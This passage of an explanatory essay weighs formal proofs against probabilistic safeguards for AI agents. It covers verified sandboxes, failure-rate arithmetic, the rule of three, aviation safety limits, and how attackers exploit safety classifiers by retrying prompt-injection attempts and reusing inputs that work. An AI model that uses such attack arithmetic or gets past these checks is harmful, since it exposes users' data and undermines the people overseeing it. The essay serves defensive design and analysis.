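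Their suggestion for modelling people is more promising. The verifier doesn't have to predict what a person will do if it requires the system to be safe for every behaviour in a broad set. But this makes the system more cautious. A car that had to allow for any pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment would have to drive very slowly. As with CaMeL's policies, the stronger the guarantee, the fewer tasks the system can complete.

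A correct proof may also describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson notes that the owner of a DNA synthesiser can't easily tell whether its circuits match the ones in the proof, and that a chatbot's user can't tell which system is answering. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that erases its cryptographic keys when it detects tampering, but they list proofs of tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

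World models remain the least developed part. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says they are still hard to build, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for future research in which machines can both learn and verify these models.

### What cheaper proofs change

Tegmark and Omohundro divide the work into four steps: discover an algorithm, specify what the code must do, write the code, and prove that it meets the specification. In 2023 they considered the last two steps the hard ones. Omohundro later cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human with a PhD by 2026. AI has made proving far easier since 2023, as the proofs for 123 software libraries show. Dickson had also expected AI to help with proofs, but saw little evidence that it would soon help as much with modelling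 and specification.

The most immediate use of proofs is to verify the code that enforces limits on AI agents, such as interpreters, permission checks and sandboxes. This code is far smaller than a language model and has precise rules, and a single flaw in it can undo the guarantee. LLMbda shows that such proofs are possible, but its theorems treat all data sources as part of the program, whereas real agents use outside tools. An untrusted AI could also submit a design with a proof that the design meets a stated goal, and a simple, trusted program could check the proof and reject the design if the proof fails.

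A specification can be wrong however good the prover is. CaMeLoT can use a language model to turn a user's request into rules for the plan. Ordinary code rejects any rule that is malformed or names a tool that doesn't exist, but a valid rule that doesn't match what the user meant can get through. The plan is then checked exactly, but against rules that are sometimes wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI systems could criticise proposed specifications and find cases where two versions conflict, though somebody would still have to decide which version was right.

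## How small a failure probability has to be

Where nobody can write down an exact rule, developers have to use safeguards that sometimes fail, and they need to know how low the failure rate must be. In cryptography, some protections fail so rarely that nobody treats them as a gamble. An attacker could guess the key to an encrypted message, but a 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and a billion computers each trying a billion keys a second would need about 5 trillion years on average to find the right one.

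### Chances too small to matter

Programs that create encryption keys often need large prime numbers, and they usually search for them with the randomised Miller–Rabin test. To test an odd number n, the program picks a random number a below n, raises it to certain powers and divides each result by n. If n is prime, the remainders always follow a particular pattern. A missing pattern therefore proves that n is not prime, but some numbers that are not prime also produce the pattern for an unlucky choice of a.

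For n = 9, the program looks at the remainders of a, a² and a⁴. If 9 were prime, the first remainder would be 1 or one of the three would be 8. Choosing a = 2 gives 2, 4 and 7, which proves that 9 isn't prime. Only a = 1 and a = 8 give the wrong answer, and they are two of the eight possible choices. Mathematicians have proved that at most a quarter of the choices mislead for any odd number that isn't prime, so the chance of error after k rounds is at most

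4^−k

After 64 rounds, the chance of error is 1 in 2^128, the same as the chance of guessing a 128-bit key on the first try. There is also a test that never errs, but the computer running it can malfunction, and the chance of that is far greater than 1 in 2^128. A deterministic guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. A probabilistic protection is therefore as good in practice as a deterministic one once its chance of failure is much smaller than the chance that one of those assumptions is false.

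ASLR has far less entropy than this, often between 16 and 29 bits. Its bound is also easier to get around, because the secret has to stay in memory as long as the program runs and every pointer contains part of it. The 4^−k bound, by contrast, holds for every number, even one an attacker constructed to fool the test, because the program picks a new random a for each round and doesn't need it afterwards.

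Encryption does need a lasting secret, though a careful program keeps the key in very few places. It also needs more entropy than ASLR because someone who has copied an encrypted message can test keys on their own computer, where nobody can count the failures or stop them after five.

The bound for encryption is only partly proved. Counting the keys shows how likely blind guessing is to succeed, but the belief that no other method is much faster rests on years of failed attacks. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two tests of that belief. In one, Claude Mythos Preview worked on AES, the most widely used cipher, which scrambles data in ten rounds when the key has 128 bits. It made the best known attack on a seven-round version at least 200 times faster, but the attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, which is far too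 many to be practical.

HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, did much worse. It had survived two years of expert review when the model found a shortcut in about 60 hours of work. The shortcut reduced the estimated effort of breaking a small version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, or from 585 years to less than five minutes at a billion steps a second. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed HAWK.

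Then in December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They did not name the affected systems. They reported no immediate threat to the public and said that the newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, do not share the weaknesses. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume the worst about anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, two common methods for exchanging keys and checking signatures. Calculations based on the number of possible keys still give the correct odds of guessing a key, but they don't cover the new attacks, which don't rely on guessing.

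### From a probability to expected harm

A failure probability is neither high nor low until someone says how often the safeguard has to work and what a failure does. Let r be the number of attempts per day, T the number of days before somebody repairs the fault, p the chance that an attempt succeeds and D the damage from one success. Then

expected harm = r × T × p × D

If attackers make 1,000 attempts a day, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, and each success does $500 of damage, the expected harm over the 30 days before a repair is $1,500. Halving any of these four factors halves the expected harm, so a company that can't halve its classifier's failure rate may get the same benefit by making repairs twice as fast. For instance, 163 days of guessing against ASLR is a long time only because most repairs take less.

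A classifier that misses 1% of attacks gives an attacker an even chance of success after 69 independent attempts, since 0.99^69 is about one half. (For any small miss rate p, the number is about 0.69/p.) At one attempt a minute, that takes a little over an hour. The time to repair then matters a great deal, because a successful attack will usually work again on an unchanged classifier. Over a day of 1,440 attempts, an attacker who has to start afresh each time succeeds about 14 times, while one who finds a working input after 100 attempts (the average) and reuses it succeeds about 1,340 times.

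Even at a failure rate of one in a million, a service with a billion uses a day would have 1,000 failures a day without anyone attacking it, and 30,000 if the fault took a month to repair. This may be tolerable if each failure is a mildly wrong answer. If each costs somebody $10,000, the service causes $10 million of harm a day. To expect less than one failure a year, its developers would need a rate below 1 in 365 billion. The average also doesn't show how failures cluster. A million failures on one day in every thousand average out to 1,000 a day, but a hospital or a bank would find them much harder to cope with than 1,000 every day.

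The formula is least useful for a single irreversible event, such as the release of a dangerous pathogen, because there is no repair time to shorten and losses can't average out over the long run. Safety then depends on the total probability over the period of exposure. A risk of 0.1% a year adds up to 9.5% over a century, and a risk of 1% a year to 63%. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total never reaches 2%. A yearly risk that would be acceptable for a short time can therefore be unacceptable if it is permanent.

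For such an event, the chance that the calculation is wrong can also matter more than the number it produces. Suppose the calculated risk is p, the chance of a serious mistake in the calculation is q, and the risk if there is a mistake is p′. The overall risk is

(1 − q) × p + q × p′

If p is one in a billion, q is one in a thousand and p′ is one in a hundred, the overall risk is about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Making p smaller would barely change that. To reduce the risk substantially, the developers would have to check their assumptions or add a safeguard that depends on different ones. HAWK's two years of expert review suggest that q is seldom negligible.

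### What testing can establish

Suppose a safeguard has passed n independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Any higher rate would produce a clean run less than 5% of the time, so testers can rule it out with 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 article by the statistician Hanley and urges surgeons to learn it. A surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a particular complication can rule out only rates above about 3%.

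| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 8 hours |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 35 days |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 95 years |

A developer can run short tests in parallel on many computers, so even the number of tests in the last row may be feasible for a classifier. It isn't feasible for an agent whose tasks take hours and need a person to judge the result. A single failure during the tests doesn't invalidate them, but it raises the number needed by more than half.

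The figure 3/n is an upper limit, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using it as a cautious estimate in further calculations can lead to worse decisions. Suppose an old safeguard has failed 1,000 times in a million trials, a rate of 0.1%, and a new one has had no failures in 1,000 trials. A company that used the upper limit of 0.3% for the new safeguard would keep the old one, even though the test results are weak evidence that the new one is better. Winkler and colleagues say it is "better to be candid than conservative", and recommend combining the test results with whatever else is known about the risk.

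The rule also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble what the safeguard will meet in use. Three thousand rewordings of ten prompts may provide little more evidence than ten tests. A new version of a model is a different system, so strictly the count starts again at zero. Stopping all of last year's attacks in testing puts no bound on how often a new kind of attack will succeed. Böhme describes a similar limit for ordinary software, where a sample of runs may support a statistical estimate for all runs but can't show that every run is safe. Automated tools had tested Suricata, a network intrusion detector, with random inputs for years before a person reading the code found a division by zero that could crash it.

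Testing gives much stronger evidence when the defender generates the randomness. In the smoothed image classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, for example, the defender controls the noise and tests the actual picture, including any changes an attacker has made. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the rule of three applies validly. With a 0.1% risk of error instead of 5%, the 3 becomes 6.9, so the highest share of votes the classifier can certify is 1 − 6.9/100,000, or 99.993%.

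### One in a billion flight hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sorts failures of aircraft systems by their effects and sets an approximate limit on the probability of each kind. No manufacturer can directly test whether a system meets the strictest limit.

| Effect of the failure | Average chance per flight hour |
|---|---|
| Minor, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload | 1 in a thousand |
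| Major, possibly with injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

By the rule of three, testing for a failure rate below one per billion flight hours would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to complete those hours.

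The limit of one in a billion per flight hour came from a rough calculation for Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted system failures on the new aircraft to cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance equally among them. The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, not to the whole aircraft.

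Engineers justify such a small probability by combining larger ones. Suppose a function is lost only if two devices both fail, and each fails on average once in 100,000 hours. A manufacturer can establish that rate with 300,000 hours of testing without a failure. If the devices fail independently, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, a tenth of the target.

This depends on the failures being independent, so the FAA counts any set of failures that the manufacturer can't show to be independent as a single failure. With narrow exceptions, it does not accept a design in which a single failure is catastrophic. Engineers also have to look for ways one event could disable both devices, for instance because they sit next to each other.

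A backup can also fail without anyone noticing. One accepted way to limit this danger is to check the backup often enough that its failure rate multiplied by the time between checks stays below 1 in 1,000. A device that fails on average once in 100,000 hours would need a check at least every 100 hours.

This arithmetic doesn't work for design mistakes. Two computers that run the same faulty program will fail together, and complex systems have too many states to test them all. For these systems the FAA accepts "development assurance", a planned process of writing down requirements, checking that they are complete and verifying that the design meets them. The process has to be more rigorous when the possible effects are worse. It gives confidence that engineers have found the errors, but not a failure rate. The agency also considers it infeasible to assign probabilities to crew errors. It warns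 that a calculation alone is generally insufficient, and that a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

The limits have stayed the same since Concorde because the agency judges that aircraft designed this way have been acceptably safe in service. That record is probably better evidence than any individual calculation. But it concerns accidents, and the outside events that engineers must consider are defined to include lightning and bird strikes but exclude sabotage.

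AI developers can't yet use most of this argument, because they have no stable failure rates for the parts of a language model and they replace models far more often than airlines replace aircraft. The rule about single failures still applies. Two classifiers trained on similar data may fail on the same attack, so by the aviation standard they count as one safeguard until someone shows that they fail independently. A developer who followed that standard would not rely on those two classifiers alone to prevent a catastrophe, however low their measured error rates.

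### Bridges and attackers

In a September 2025 editorial, which Bouma (2025) reposted in full, The Economist advised AI developers to copy Victorian engineers. It argued that because language models' output is partly random, a deterministic approach to safety is inadequate, and developers should work with margins, tolerances and error rates. They might use a more capable model than the task requires, limit the number of outside queries according to the damage a hostile one could do, and avoid giving a system access to every secret. The editorial called for limits on AI similar to a bridge's weight limit, which is well below the load that engineers calculate the bridge can bear.

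Willison agrees with much of this for software in general but not for security, where "99% is a failing grade". Unlike traffic on a bridge, an attacker searches for whatever weakness remains. Of the three conditions for data theft, he thinks the system's ability to send data out is usually the easiest to remove.

The editorial is wrong to infer from random behaviour that guarantees are inadequate. A sandbox with no network connection blocks every transmission, whether or not the program inside behaves predictably. Removing the randomness wouldn't make a model safe either, since a deterministic model can give the same wrong answer every time. Contrary to the analogy, bridge engineers don't rely on spare strength alone. After wind destroyed the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in 1940, they changed the shape of later bridges so that wind would not set them swinging in the same way.

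Willison's objection to 99% protection is right, but it doesn't rule out every protection that could fail. An attacker searching for the one working key among 2^128 will not find it. The objection is also weaker when attempts are few and each success does little damage. Suppose an outsider can send ten messages to a company's agent before an employee notices, and each has an independent 1% chance of deceiving it. If a success can only trigger a $200 refund, the expected loss is $20, which the company might reasonably accept. If the first success releases a customer database and does $5 million of damage, the same error rate gives a 9.6% chance of losing the database and an expected loss of about $480,000. In that case, the company should cut off the agent's access to the database.

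Tolerances therefore suit accidents, as well as attacks where the defender can count the attempts, limit the damage and fix the fault before it is widely exploited. Ordinary mistakes by an AI agent often meet these conditions if its work stays similar to what its developers tested. Data theft usually doesn't, because attempts take little effort, a working attack spreads and nobody can take the data back.

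Two of the editorial's own suggestions are closer to Willison's position than to bridge building. Whatever the model's error rate, limiting outside queries reduces the number of attempts, and withholding secrets reduces what an attacker gains by succeeding. Using a more capable model is the weakest of the suggestions against an attacker, who, unlike the load on a bridge, can study the system first. It can lower the failure rate on known attacks, but Claude Fable 5.1's rate rose from 0.1% to 57% when it faced a better attacker.
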